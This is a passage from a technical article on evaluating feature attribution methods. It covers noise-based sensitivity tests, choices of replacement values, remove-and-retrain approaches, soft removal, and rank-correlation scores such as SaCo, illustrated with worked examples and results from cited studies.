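Small noise almost never pushes x<sub>1</sub> below zero, so x<sub>1</sub>, the more important feature, seems irrelevant. At σ = 2 the features come out in the right order, and at σ = 20 they are reversed again. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a similar threshold model to criticise PGI, and argues that nobody can tune the noise without knowing in advance which explanation is right. Decision trees are built from thresholds like this one, so the problem is likely to be common in tree models. The best an evaluator can do is run the test at several noise levels and trust only the patterns in the curve that appear at all of them.

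The formula for the linear case holds approximately for small noise in a smooth model, with the gradient at x in place of the weights. A logistic model's gradient is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.99. Uncertain predictions therefore dominate the average in the Gaussian version, while confident predictions dominate it in the adversarial version because flipping them takes a larger change. As a result, the two versions can disagree over a dataset even if they agree on every input.

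Too few draws also make the curve jagged. In a linear model, the effect of one draw has a standard deviation of about 76% of its mean. Averaging ten draws on one note leaves an error of about 24%, so small spikes on a single note may be due to chance. Averaging one draw from each of 10,000 notes brings the error below 1%.

### Features on different scales

According to *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024), PGI adds noise with the same σ to every feature, so its result depends on the features' units. Suppose a credit model gives income a weight of 0.0001 per dollar. An income of $50,000 contributes 5 to the output. If the lender records income in thousands of dollars, the value becomes 50, the weight becomes 0.1, and the contribution is still 5. But noise with σ = 1 now has an effect of 0.08 instead of 0.00008.

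Scaling the noise to each feature's standard deviation s<sub>i</sub> removes the dependence on units. The height of the curve is then proportional to the square root of Σ(w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>)², so it reflects how much each feature typically moves the output across the dataset. It still doesn't reflect what a feature contributed to a particular prediction.

### Noise on features that were zero

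Clinical notes encoded as word counts or similar scores raise a further problem, because any one note lacks many of the words on the list. If a note never mentions "sepsis", that entry is zero. With a baseline of zero, its contribution is also zero, and the word ranks below every word that raised the probability. But noise on the entry changes a linear model's output as much as it would in a note that mentions sepsis many times. A window near the bottom of a correct ranking can therefore produce a spike because it contains important words that are absent from the note.

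Half of the noise draws also make an absent word's entry negative. The network was not trained on negative entries, so its response to them may be arbitrary. Setting negative values back to zero avoids this problem, but in a linear model it also halves the average effect of perturbing an absent word, which makes absent and present words hard to compare.

Hsieh and colleagues regard sensitivity to absent features as an advantage. In their images of handwritten digits, a 1 can turn into a 4 or a 7 if white pixels appear to its left, so the black pixels there support the prediction of a 1. Yin and colleagues make a similar point about the word "hate" in a review that the model classified as positive. Removing the word has little effect, but an adversarial change to it might flip the prediction. Whether such features belong near the top depends on whether the ranking should cover what could have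 changed the prediction or only what contributed to it.

### Yin and colleagues' comparison

Yin and colleagues tested whether the same attribution methods score best under removal and adversarial change. They used 200 test samples each of sentences from film reviews (SST-2), Yelp reviews and news articles (AG News). They explained the predictions of two classifiers, BERT (a transformer) and a BiLSTM (an older recurrent design), and averaged the results over three training runs.

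The table lists comprehensiveness (higher is better), then sensitivity (lower is better). VaPGD, one of the paper's own methods, scores each word by how far an attack moves its embedding.

| Method | BERT, SST-2 | BERT, Yelp | BERT, AG News | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, Yelp | BiLSTM, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 / 0.853 | 0.166 / 1.641 | 0.039 / 1.790 | 0.162 / 5.394 | 0.035 / 14.242 | 0.062 / 13.712 |
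| Gradient | 0.371 / 0.546 | 0.273 / 1.034 | 0.251 / 1.041 | 0.196 / 3.448 | 0.139 / 9.438 | 0.061 / 10.485 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 / 0.711 | 0.417 / 1.350 | 0.284 / 1.251 | 0.606 / 4.500 | 0.780 / 12.394 | 0.657 / 12.608 |
| LIME | 0.562 / 0.626 | 0.511 / 1.260 | 0.461 / 1.178 | 0.609 / 4.367 | 0.378 / 12.504 | 0.591 / 11.915 |
| VaPGD | 0.373 / 0.542 | 0.285 / 1.022 | 0.256 / 0.995 | 0.229 / 3.420 | 0.166 / 8.943 | 0.113 / 9.740 |

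The disagreement is largest for the BiLSTM on AG News. Integrated gradients had the best comprehensiveness, while the plain gradient did no better than chance. On sensitivity, the gradient did far better than integrated gradients, which wasn't much better than chance. This is what we would expect from the linear case, since integrated gradients estimates contributions and the gradient estimates weights.

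VaPGD had the best sensitivity in all six columns, but it relies on the same kind of attack as the test. Its lead over the plain gradient was sometimes tiny, such as 0.542 against 0.546. The 2021 experiment used classifiers that are very small by current standards, so its scores are no guide to today's language models, but the reason for the disagreement doesn't depend on model size.

Yin and colleagues also tested how well each score reflects the order of the top four words. In 50 film-review sentences, they replaced the four words one by one with random others, starting with the least important. Both scores moved steadily away from their starting values. Comprehensiveness changed by similar amounts at each step, while sensitivity changed more when a more important word was replaced. They took this as a sign that sensitivity better preserves the order. But they used LIME's words for one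 score and VaPGD's for the other, so the difference may come from the attribution methods.

Small changes had their clearest advantage with a model that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. Removing words disrupted the structure much more than adversarially changing their embeddings did. The similarity between the model's outputs before and after was about 0.8 for removal and 0.95 for adversarial change.

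### Other tests called sensitivity

Some tests with similar names measure how much the *explanation* changes when the input does. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes Max Sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation over a set of slightly perturbed inputs. In a separate test called stability, Yin and colleagues replace up to four words with synonyms, keeping the model's probability nearly constant, and look for the replacement that most reorders the ranking.

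A ranking can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. For BERT on Yelp reviews, LIME had the best comprehensiveness of any method, but its stability was 0.002, meaning that the worst synonyms left almost no correlation between the old and new rankings. The explanation method isn't always at fault for this instability, because the model may actually have used different words. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual notion of stability largely ignores differences in the model's outputs, and call for a metric that exposes weaknesses in the attribution method rather than in the network.

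| Name | Change to the input | Quantity measured | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (Yin and colleagues) | Attack on the top-ranked words | Smallest change that flips the prediction | Low |
| Sensitivity (Zhou and colleagues) | Gaussian noise on ranked features | Change in the model's output | High |
| Max Sensitivity | Slight change to the input | Largest change in the explanation | Low |
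| Stability (Yin and colleagues) | Synonyms that barely affect the output | Correlation between the two rankings | High |

DFKI's catalogue also lists Sensitivity-n, which uses no noise. It perturbs sets of n features and correlates the change in output with the sum of those features' attribution scores.

Manna and Sett (2024) use "sensitivity" in yet another sense in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*. They alter a text until the model changes its prediction, then measure how much the explanation has changed. They count a large change as good, on the grounds that the model must have reasoned differently. For BERT on SST-2, the plain gradient scored between 0.04 and 0.18 and LIME between 0.74 and 0.86. But the gradient beat LIME under Yin and colleagues' definition, on the same dataset and with the same type of model.

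## What stands in for the removed features

Most models can't run with part of the input missing, so the evaluator has to substitute another value for each feature the window test removes. Zhou and colleagues did not say what replacement they used, but even for a linear model this choice can determine whether a curve rises or falls.

### Zeros and absent words

If a word doesn't occur in a note, its count is already zero, so replacing the count with zero leaves the model's output unchanged, however much weight the model gives the word. This applies to most of the words on the list for any one note, even though zero seems the natural replacement for a word count because it means that the word is absent.

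Suppose a linear model receives a 1 for each word a note contains and a 0 for each word it lacks. "Sepsis" has a weight of 0.40 and occurs in 10% of notes, while "daily" has a weight of 0.05 and occurs in 90%. The table shows the average absolute change in the output when the evaluator removes each word alone.

| Replacement value | "sepsis" | "daily" |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| Average over all notes | 0.072 | 0.009 |
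| Value from another note, chosen at random | 0.072 | 0.009 |

When zeros replace the removed words, "daily" seems slightly more important than "sepsis", because removing it changes nine out of ten notes. With the other two replacement values, "sepsis" seems eight times as important as "daily", partly because the replacement can also add "sepsis" to notes that lack it.

Feature permutation uses values from other notes, so it ranks "sepsis" first, and this ranking fails a test that replaces features with zeros. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, averaged over the notes, ranks "daily" first and fails a test that replaces features with averages, though neither ranking contains a mistake. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, warn that using a replacement value other than the attribution method's own baseline can bias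 the evaluation. Using the method's baseline as the replacement value works when testing a single method. An evaluator comparing several methods would have to test each with a different value, or accept that one value favours some of them.

Replacing features with their averages also fails completely if the distance is a signed difference. In a linear model, the replacement raises the output for some notes by exactly as much, in total, as it lowers it for others, so the comprehensiveness curve is zero at every window, whatever the ranking.

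In images, zero usually means black, which a network can treat as evidence. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as containing a tumour. When they black out only irrelevant parts of the scan, the network classifies it as "healthy", although the tumour is still visible.

### Other replacement values

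An average can be a value that no real input has. In the example above, every altered note would have a value of 0.1 for "sepsis". For images, the average is a flat colour, and a network can easily learn to recognise flat patches as missing.

Blurring avoids hard edges, but it works only for data such as images and sound, where neighbouring values are related. It also leaves broad shapes and colours in place, so blurring an important window will have little effect if the model relies on them.

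A value borrowed from another sample is realistic on its own but may not fit the rest of the input. For example, a note about a male patient could end up mentioning pregnancy. The borrowed value may also support the same diagnosis as the one it replaces, so the evaluator needs to average the results over several draws.

Imputation predicts the missing value from the remaining features, which gives a more plausible input but can undo the removal. If "clostridium" is still in the note, a good imputation model will put "difficile" back. The curve then shows only the effect of information in the window that the remaining features don't supply, so redundant words look even less important than they do when replaced with zeros.

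Language models offer more direct options. Some have a mask token, a special symbol that stands for a hidden word, but it represents a missing word only if the model was trained to treat it that way. Deleting the word shifts later words to new positions. In a transformer, the evaluator can instead use attention masking, which blocks the rest of the network from using the chosen words or image patches.

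The tree-based model XGBoost accepts missing values, but Sridhar and colleagues found that leaving removed features blank could distort its predictions more than filling in averages did.

### Missing information or a strange input?

The main objection to removal tests is that the output may change because the altered input is unlike the data the model was trained on (out-of-distribution), and not because the model has lost information it needed.

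In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs with the average colour. An image network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones, but reached 63.53% after retraining from scratch on altered photographs. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such images.

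They also built a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of which carry information about the answer, and tested the worst possible ranking, with those 4 at the bottom. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and reached the informative ones.

This second result is less clear than it seems. Their formula gives all 16 features a common source of noise. A linear model can use the 12 features that carry no information about the answer to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other 4. The fitted model may well depend on those 12, in which case a faithful ranking shouldn't put them all at the bottom. The retrained model learned to do without them, but that shows which features the task requires, and faithfulness concerns the features that one particular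 model uses.

Sridhar and colleagues call the distortion missingness bias. They measure it by removing features at random and comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after. A large shift suggests that the altered inputs push the model towards one class, as with "healthy" in the brain scans. But some shift would be reasonable even for a perfect classifier, because when almost all the features are missing, the best prediction is always the most common class.

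### Which curve is most exposed

The three curves alter very different amounts of the input.

| Curve | 250 words, windows of five | 50 topics, windows of five |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 2% replaced | 10% replaced |
| Sufficiency | 98% replaced | 90% replaced |
| Sensitivity | 2% with added noise | 10% with added noise |

Sridhar and colleagues report that the severity of missingness bias is strongly correlated with the share of features removed. The sufficiency curve is therefore by far the most exposed to this bias, because it removes everything except one window of five words, which produces an input unlike anything the network was trained on. Removing only that window leaves a nearly normal note.

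Sparse word counts make this worse. If each of the five words in a window occurs independently in 10% of notes, then 59% of notes contain none of them. Keeping only that window and setting everything else to zero turns all those notes into the same blank input. The height of the sufficiency curve then depends mostly on the network's output for a blank note rather than on the five words.

An artefact doesn't necessarily distort the trend, however. Every window replaces the same number of features, so if the unusual replacement values add 0.05 to each distance, the whole curve moves up by 0.05 and the windows stay in the same order. The artefact can distort the trend in a cumulative curve, because the share of replaced features grows at every step.

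The trend does become unreliable if the artefact is much larger than the signal. If the network returns 0.02 for any nearly empty note, whichever five words remain, the sufficiency curve for a note that originally scored 0.90 is flat at 0.88. Comprehensiveness is most vulnerable at the bottom of the ranking, where the true effects are so small that even a slight artefact can reorder the windows.

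Artefacts can also differ between windows. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in two ways, both unrelated to the model. A network retrained on photographs with scattered pixels missing was 71% accurate, but one retrained with a single rectangle missing was 28% accurate. In a window test on images, the top-ranked pixels may form a solid patch while the lower-ranked ones are scattered. The comprehensiveness curve could then fall partly because of the shapes of the windows, a problem that doesn't arise with word counts because they have no spatial arrangement.

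### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method and each removal level, the evaluator:

1. ranks the pixels of every training and test image;
2. replaces the top-ranked share with the average colour;
3. trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images;
4. measures its accuracy on the altered test images.

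Removing the features that a good ranking places highest should make accuracy fall sharply. One study tested 18 attribution methods at five removal levels on three image collections, with five training runs each, for a total of 1,350 trained networks. Many popular methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

Using ROAR in the window test would require training a new network for every point on a curve. With 50 windows, two removal curves and five runs, that is 500 networks for one attribution method. This is feasible for a small network that takes 250 numbers, but not for a large language model. The results would also be hard to interpret, because a retrained network can use related words in place of any five that are missing. The comprehensiveness curve might be almost flat even if the original network relied heavily on the first window.

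Cai and colleagues offer another explanation for the poor results in ROAR. If an image contains evidence for two classes, features that favour the second class have negative scores for the first. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so these features stay in the image. They may still be informative about the first class, and the retrained network learns to use them. When Cai and colleagues ran ROAR on three small image datasets and removed 90% of the features, all three attribution methods they tested did worse than random.

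One paper proposes keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training passes, this is about 100 times as fast as full retraining. Integrated gradients came first on all three small datasets. The paper treats this as a sign that the new test works, since theory predicted that result, but the argument is partly circular if the test is meant to find the best method. On a larger transformer, integrated gradients did little better than chance.

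### The shape of the mask

Retraining creates its own problem, because the network can learn to infer the class from the outline of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, where they trained a network only on masks, which are black-and-white maps of the pixels an attribution method had selected. For one method, the network classified almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. When a retrained network uses these outlines, accuracy stays high after the pixels are removed, so a good ranking scores badly.

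An alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels hard to spot. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one, and adds a little noise. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the averaging equations for all the missing pixels together.

The ROAD study tested consistency by ranking eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first. Without retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed replacement colour and 0.58 with ROAD's replacement. Retraining made little difference with ROAD's replacement: the rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. Skipping retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903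 seconds to 33.

These results come from small image networks that are several years old, and later work has found a weakness in both ROAR and ROAD. Song and colleagues smoothed the attribution maps with a simple blur before running the tests. The blur uses no information about the model, so it can't make a map more informative about the model. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons for ROAR and 78 of 81 for ROAD. Smooth masks seem to score better on both tests because they remove coherent pieces of the image.

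The window test avoids mask leakage if all inputs share one ranking, because the mask for a given window is then the same for every note and carries no information about the diagnosis. If each note has its own ranking, the masks could leak information, but a network that isn't retrained has had no chance to learn what they mean. ROAD's replacement can't be used directly on word counts anyway, because a word in a list has no neighbours to average.

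### Soft removal

A gentler approach for text is to remove only part of each word. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly zero some of the numbers in each word's embedding:

$$x_i' = x_i \odot e_i, \qquad e_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Each number in word i's embedding is kept with probability q<sub>i</sub>. For soft sufficiency, q<sub>i</sub> is the word's attribution score a<sub>i</sub>, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so most of an important word's embedding is kept. For soft comprehensiveness, q<sub>i</sub> is 1 − a<sub>i</sub>, so the most is removed from the embeddings of important words.

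They checked how often each metric gives a real explanation a better score than a random one. Soft comprehensiveness did so 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency did so 46.2% of the time, compared with 34.9% for ordinary sufficiency. The soft version did better in both cases, but chance alone would give 50% if there were no ties. Ties count as failures, which may explain some of the low figures.

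Soft removal depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, which gives an unfair advantage to methods that score everything highly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) studies a version that keeps or drops whole words. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores, so higher scores keep more of the text. On film reviews, one method kept 8 words on average, while random scores kept 80. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, higher than every method except the paper's own, which kept 62 words and scored 0.138.

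Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04 would keep 30% of the words. Setting α to 0.5 changes the scores to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which would keep half the words and leave the order unchanged.

With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models tested, as they should. On comprehensiveness, they still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered embeddings may differ from natural text, so controlling the amount of information doesn't remove the out-of-distribution problem.

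The window test keeps or removes the same number of features at every step. But when the features are sparse word counts and the replacements are zeros, removing a window of common words changes more entries than removing a window of rare words. An evaluator can check this by counting how many non-zero entries each window removes from an average note.

A soft version of the window test would zero the same share, say half, of every embedding in a window, so that the result depended only on the order of the features. This wouldn't work for Zhou and colleagues' network, where each feature is a single number.

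### How much the choice changes results

Recent comparisons show that which attribution method seems best often depends on the replacement value. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed image patches and measured the deletion area, where lower is better.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in the scan | White | Attention masking |
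|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random ranking did almost as well as the best method and slightly better than HiResCAM, but with attention masking, all three methods clearly beat the random ranking. The "black" and "white" values lay outside the range of any test scan, so the model was probably reacting to the patches themselves. The differences between the two best methods are too small to matter, and the classifier was only 57% accurate, but the contrast with the random ranking is large.

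Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, compared three ways to replace features in images, audio and recordings of brain activity: zeros, interpolation from neighbouring values, and values from an adversarially altered copy of the input. The alteration was just strong enough that replacing every feature reduced accuracy to about chance. For all six types of data and features, the attribution method that ranked best with adversarial replacement differed from the one that ranked best with zeros or interpolation. Zeros and interpolation gave the same best method for four of the six.

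The replacements were tested using random rankings. Removing features from the top of a random ranking should reduce accuracy as much as removing them from the bottom, so any average gap in accuracy must come from the replacement. For time segments of brain recordings, the gap was 0.126 with zeros, 0.006 with interpolation and 0.003 with adversarial values. For audio spectrograms, it was 0.002 with zeros, 0.088 with interpolation and 0.001 with adversarial values. So neither zeros nor interpolation is safe for every kind of data.

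Hsieh, Fang and Wei conclude that adversarial replacement reduces bias, but like added noise, it also makes the test reward ranking features by sensitivity instead of contribution. This could explain why adversarial replacement always favoured a variant of the plain gradient for audio and brain recordings, while replacing features with zeros often favoured integrated gradients.

Another option is to keep the replacement unchanged and correct the model's output. Sridhar and colleagues fit a linear correction that maps the model's outputs on altered inputs back towards its original predictions, with a separate correction for each share of features removed. For ten diagnoses this takes only 110 parameters, and on their medical datasets it was often at least as effective as retraining. For a sufficiency curve, an evaluator could fit one correction on inputs that keep five random features and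 apply it to every window. The curve would then describe the corrected model, so the evaluator should show the uncorrected curve next to it.

### What to report

Since no replacement value is neutral, an evaluator should state which one the test used and recompute the removal curves with at least one other. For example, *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for image models, reports a pixel-removal test with the average colour, then repeats it with blurred pixels using the same attribution maps.

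For word counts, zero and the count from a random other note make a good pair of replacement values, because zero leaves absent words absent, while a borrowed count can add them. With 250 features and windows of five, repeating both removal curves with one borrowed value per feature raises the number of model calls per sample from 151 to 251.

The two curves will usually differ in height, so the evaluator can compare the order of the windows by ranking them by height under each replacement and reporting the rank correlation. The evaluator can also report any window that breaks the expected trend under only one replacement. If window 7 breaks the trend with zeros but not with borrowed values, the most likely cause is the replacement or a difference in how often the window's words occur. A window that breaks the trend under both replacements is better evidence of a misplaced feature, although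 an interaction could still explain it.

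## Turning a curve into a score and allowing for chance

A real window curve almost never follows its expected trend at every step. To compare rankings, an evaluator needs a score for how closely the curve follows the trend, and needs to know how high that score could be by chance.

### Why "is it monotone?" is a poor question

Suppose a ranking is correct, and the top three of its ten windows have clear effects while the other seven have none. The measured effects of those seven will still differ slightly because of the choice of notes, replacement values or noise draws. Seven such values land in falling order by chance only once in 7! = 5,040 times, so this correct ranking almost always fails a yes-or-no test of whether the effects fall from each window to the next. With 50 windows, 40 of which have no effect, the chance of passing is about one in 8 × 10<sup>47</sup>.

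A random ranking of ten windows passes even less often, once in 10! (3.6 million) tries. A pass would therefore be strong evidence, but in practice nearly every ranking fails. *DocXEval* compared 13 attribution methods using, among other measures, a yes-or-no monotonicity score. The score was 0 most of the time because minor noise was enough to break an otherwise steady curve. All or nearly all the methods were statistically indistinguishable on this score, and it did not correlate with the other faithfulness scores.

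*Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection* (2022) uses a less strict version, the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order. In the perfect ranking above, three of the nine neighbouring pairs are certain to be in order and each of the other six has an even chance, so the average score is 0.67, against 0.50 for a random ranking. But comparing only neighbours misses large mistakes. If the bottom half of a ranking is placed above the top half, the effects might be 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6. Eight of the nine neighbouring pairs are in order, although the five strongest windows are at the bottom.

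### Rank correlation

Comparing every pair of windows catches that mistake. Kendall's correlation is the number of pairs in the expected order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. For the swapped halves it is (20 − 25)/45, or −0.11. Spearman's correlation uses the distance d<sub>k</sub> between each window's position and the position its effect would give it:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

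Every window in the swapped example is five places from its expected rank, so ρ = −0.52. For both measures, 1 means the curve follows the expected trend exactly, whether falling or rising, and −1 means it runs the opposite way.

The perfect ranking with seven empty windows averages only 0.53 on Kendall's correlation and 0.66 on Spearman's. The highest expected score therefore depends on how many windows have a real effect, which varies between models. A correlation of 0.6 could come from a perfect ranking of a model that uses few features or from a flawed ranking of a model that uses many.

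### Monotonicity correlation

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, apply Spearman's correlation to single features. They argue that a feature's importance should be proportional to how imprecise the prediction would be if we didn't know the feature's value. For feature i, they hold the other features fixed, let feature i vary over its possible values, and average the resulting loss l relative to the original output y*:

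$$e_i = \int l\big(y^*, f_i(x_i)\big)\, p(x_i)\, dx_i$$

Here f<sub>i</sub> is the model as a function of feature i alone. The score is Spearman's correlation between the absolute attributions |a<sub>i</sub>| and the losses e<sub>i</sub>. They call it monotonicity, and later papers call it monotonicity correlation to distinguish it from the yes-or-no score. The score can be applied to windows by replacing |a<sub>i</sub>| with each window's total absolute attribution. It then equals the correlation between position and effect whenever those totals decrease down the ranking.

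This score often disagrees with cumulative ones. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) compared 15 attribution methods on photographs, using three datasets and two networks. Multiplying the gradient by the input gave the best monotonicity correlation, 0.375, but its deletion area of 0.199 was more than twice the best method's 0.090 (lower is better). A variant of integrated gradients that averages over 16 randomised paths came second on both deletion and insertion, yet its monotonicity correlation of 0.230 was below the plain gradient's 0.252. The gradient scored the same with and without its signs, as we would expect from a score that uses absolute values.

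A score based on removing features one at a time also favours attribution methods that work the same way. In *DocXEval*, occlusion and feature ablation did considerably better than the other methods on monotonicity correlation. Both methods score features by replacing them and measuring the change in output, and the evaluation used the same replacement values, so their better results are partly due to their similarity to the test.

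### SaCo

The scores so far treat every pair of windows alike. If an attribution method gives two windows totals of 1.01 and 1.00, it hardly matters which has the larger effect, but if the totals are 6 and 1, the wrong order is a serious mistake. Wu and colleagues take this into account in the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo, which they designed for their test on groups of pixels. Let s<sub>k</sub> be the total attribution in window k and E<sub>k</sub> the fall in the predicted class's probability when that window alone is replaced. Then

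$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \sigma_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } E_i \ge E_j \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose three windows have attributions of 6, 3 and 1 and effects of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Pair of windows | Difference in attribution | Effects | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0.4 and 0.1, right order | +3 |
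| 1 and 3 | 5 | 0.4 and 0.2, right order | +5 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 0.1 and 0.2, wrong order | −2 |

The contributions add up to 6 and the differences add up to 10, so SaCo is 0.6. Kendall's correlation is 0.33 because two pairs are right and one is wrong. SaCo is higher because the wrong pair has the smallest difference in attribution.

Multiplying all the attributions by a constant leaves the score unchanged, but changing their relative spacing changes it. With the same effects, attributions of 6, 5 and 1 score 0.2, while 6, 1.1 and 1 score 0.98. A method that puts nearly all its attribution in one window can therefore score close to 1 as long as that window has the largest effect, even if the rest of its ranking is uninformative.

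SaCo is closely related to Spearman's correlation. If no two effects are equal and t<sub>k</sub> is the rank of window k's effect, from 1 for the smallest to K for the largest, the sum over pairs simplifies to

$$F = \frac{\sum_k s_k\,(2t_k - K - 1)}{\sum_k s_k\,(K + 1 - 2k)}$$

When the attributions are evenly spaced, such as 3, 2, 1, SaCo equals Spearman's correlation. It uses the sizes of the attributions but only the order of the effects, so a tiny difference in effect counts as much as a large one.

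The weights make SaCo less sensitive to noise at the bottom of the curve. Suppose the ten windows in the opening example have attributions of 10, 6, 3, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the 45 pairs, 21 are between two of the seven empty windows, but these have only 4% of the total weight, so the perfect ranking has an average SaCo of 0.96. The last two columns describe a single curve when the ranking is unrelated to the effects.

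| Score | Perfect ranking, average | By chance, average | By chance, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring pairs in order | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Kendall's correlation | 0.53 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.66 | 0 | 0.33 |
| SaCo | 0.96 | 0 | 0.42 |

SaCo's advantage is smaller than it appears in the second column, because its score also varies more by chance. The perfect ranking is 1.6 standard deviations above chance on the first score, 2.1 on Kendall's, 2.0 on Spearman's and 2.3 on SaCo.

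### Equal effects

Wu and colleagues first state their expectation as a strict inequality, in which the window with the higher attribution has the larger effect. But their printed algorithm uses "greater than or equal to", so it adds the full weight when two effects are equal. Every ranking therefore scores a perfect 1 if the model's output stays the same whichever window the evaluator replaces. This happens, for example, with the earlier "or" model when each window holds one feature.

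Exact ties are probably rare in photographs but common in word counts, where replacing absent words with zeros changes nothing. If a note contains no words from 30 of the 50 windows, 435 of the 1,225 pairs are tied. With evenly spaced attributions, a random ranking would average about 0.36 instead of 0. Counting tied pairs as zero in the numerator but keeping their weight in the denominator brings the average back to 0. For attributions of 6, 3 and 1 and effects of 0.4, 0 and 0, this correction lowers the score from 1 to 0.8.

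### SaCo on image models

Wu and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on three vision transformers and three collections of photographs. They first compared SaCo with the AOPC, the cumulative score described earlier, on a picture of a linnet whose ranked pixels were split into ten windows. They used two real methods and a set of random attributions. Under all three rankings, the model's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 once the top 30% of pixels were gone and hardly changed afterwards, so all three had a high AOPC. Replacing one window at a time revealed differences between them. For Transformer Attribution, the effects closely followed the attributions. For raw attention, which uses the network's attention weights directly, windows 3 to 6 had almost no effect. The random attributions had a SaCo score near zero.

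On all three collections, random attributions averaged near zero on SaCo, while most real methods scored above zero. On the cumulative scores, random attributions sometimes beat established methods, including Transformer Attribution. However, a random ranking can still get a high SaCo score on a single image. Uniformly random pixel scores produce evenly spaced window totals, so SaCo behaves like Spearman's correlation, and with ten windows about 7% of random rankings score 0.5 or more.

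Wu and colleagues also ranked the images by each score and correlated the rankings. SaCo's correlations with four cumulative scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.22, while those four correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. They conclude that SaCo measures a complementary aspect of faithfulness. That is plausible given the difference in design, but chance may explain part of the gap, since a score based on ten effects from one image is noisy, which weakens its correlation with other scores. A low correlation also doesn't show which score is better.

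### SaCo in pulse measurement

Two studies from 2026 apply SaCo to a network that estimates a person's pulse from small changes in skin colour on video. Chen and Nordling (2026), in *Explaining RhythmFormer*, divided each video's pixels into eight windows and replaced one window at a time with the average intensity. The network outputs a waveform instead of a class, so they measured the effect of each replacement as the mean absolute difference between the waveforms before and after it. On 141 clips of 12 people, the median score was between 0.84 and 0.85 for three attention-based methods and 0.92 for a fourth, Beyond Intuition, which also uses gradients.

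A median score can hide a problem in a single clip. The lowest score for Beyond Intuition was −0.53, in a clip where the person rubbed an eye during 6 of the 160 frames. When Chen and Nordling replaced those frames with neighbouring ones, the score rose to 0.76, and the other three methods' scores also recovered.

Across the clips, the correlation between SaCo and the error in estimated heart rate was close to zero, at most 0.04 in absolute value for every method. This isn't a fault in the score, because a ranking can correctly show which features a model relies on even when the model's estimate is wrong.

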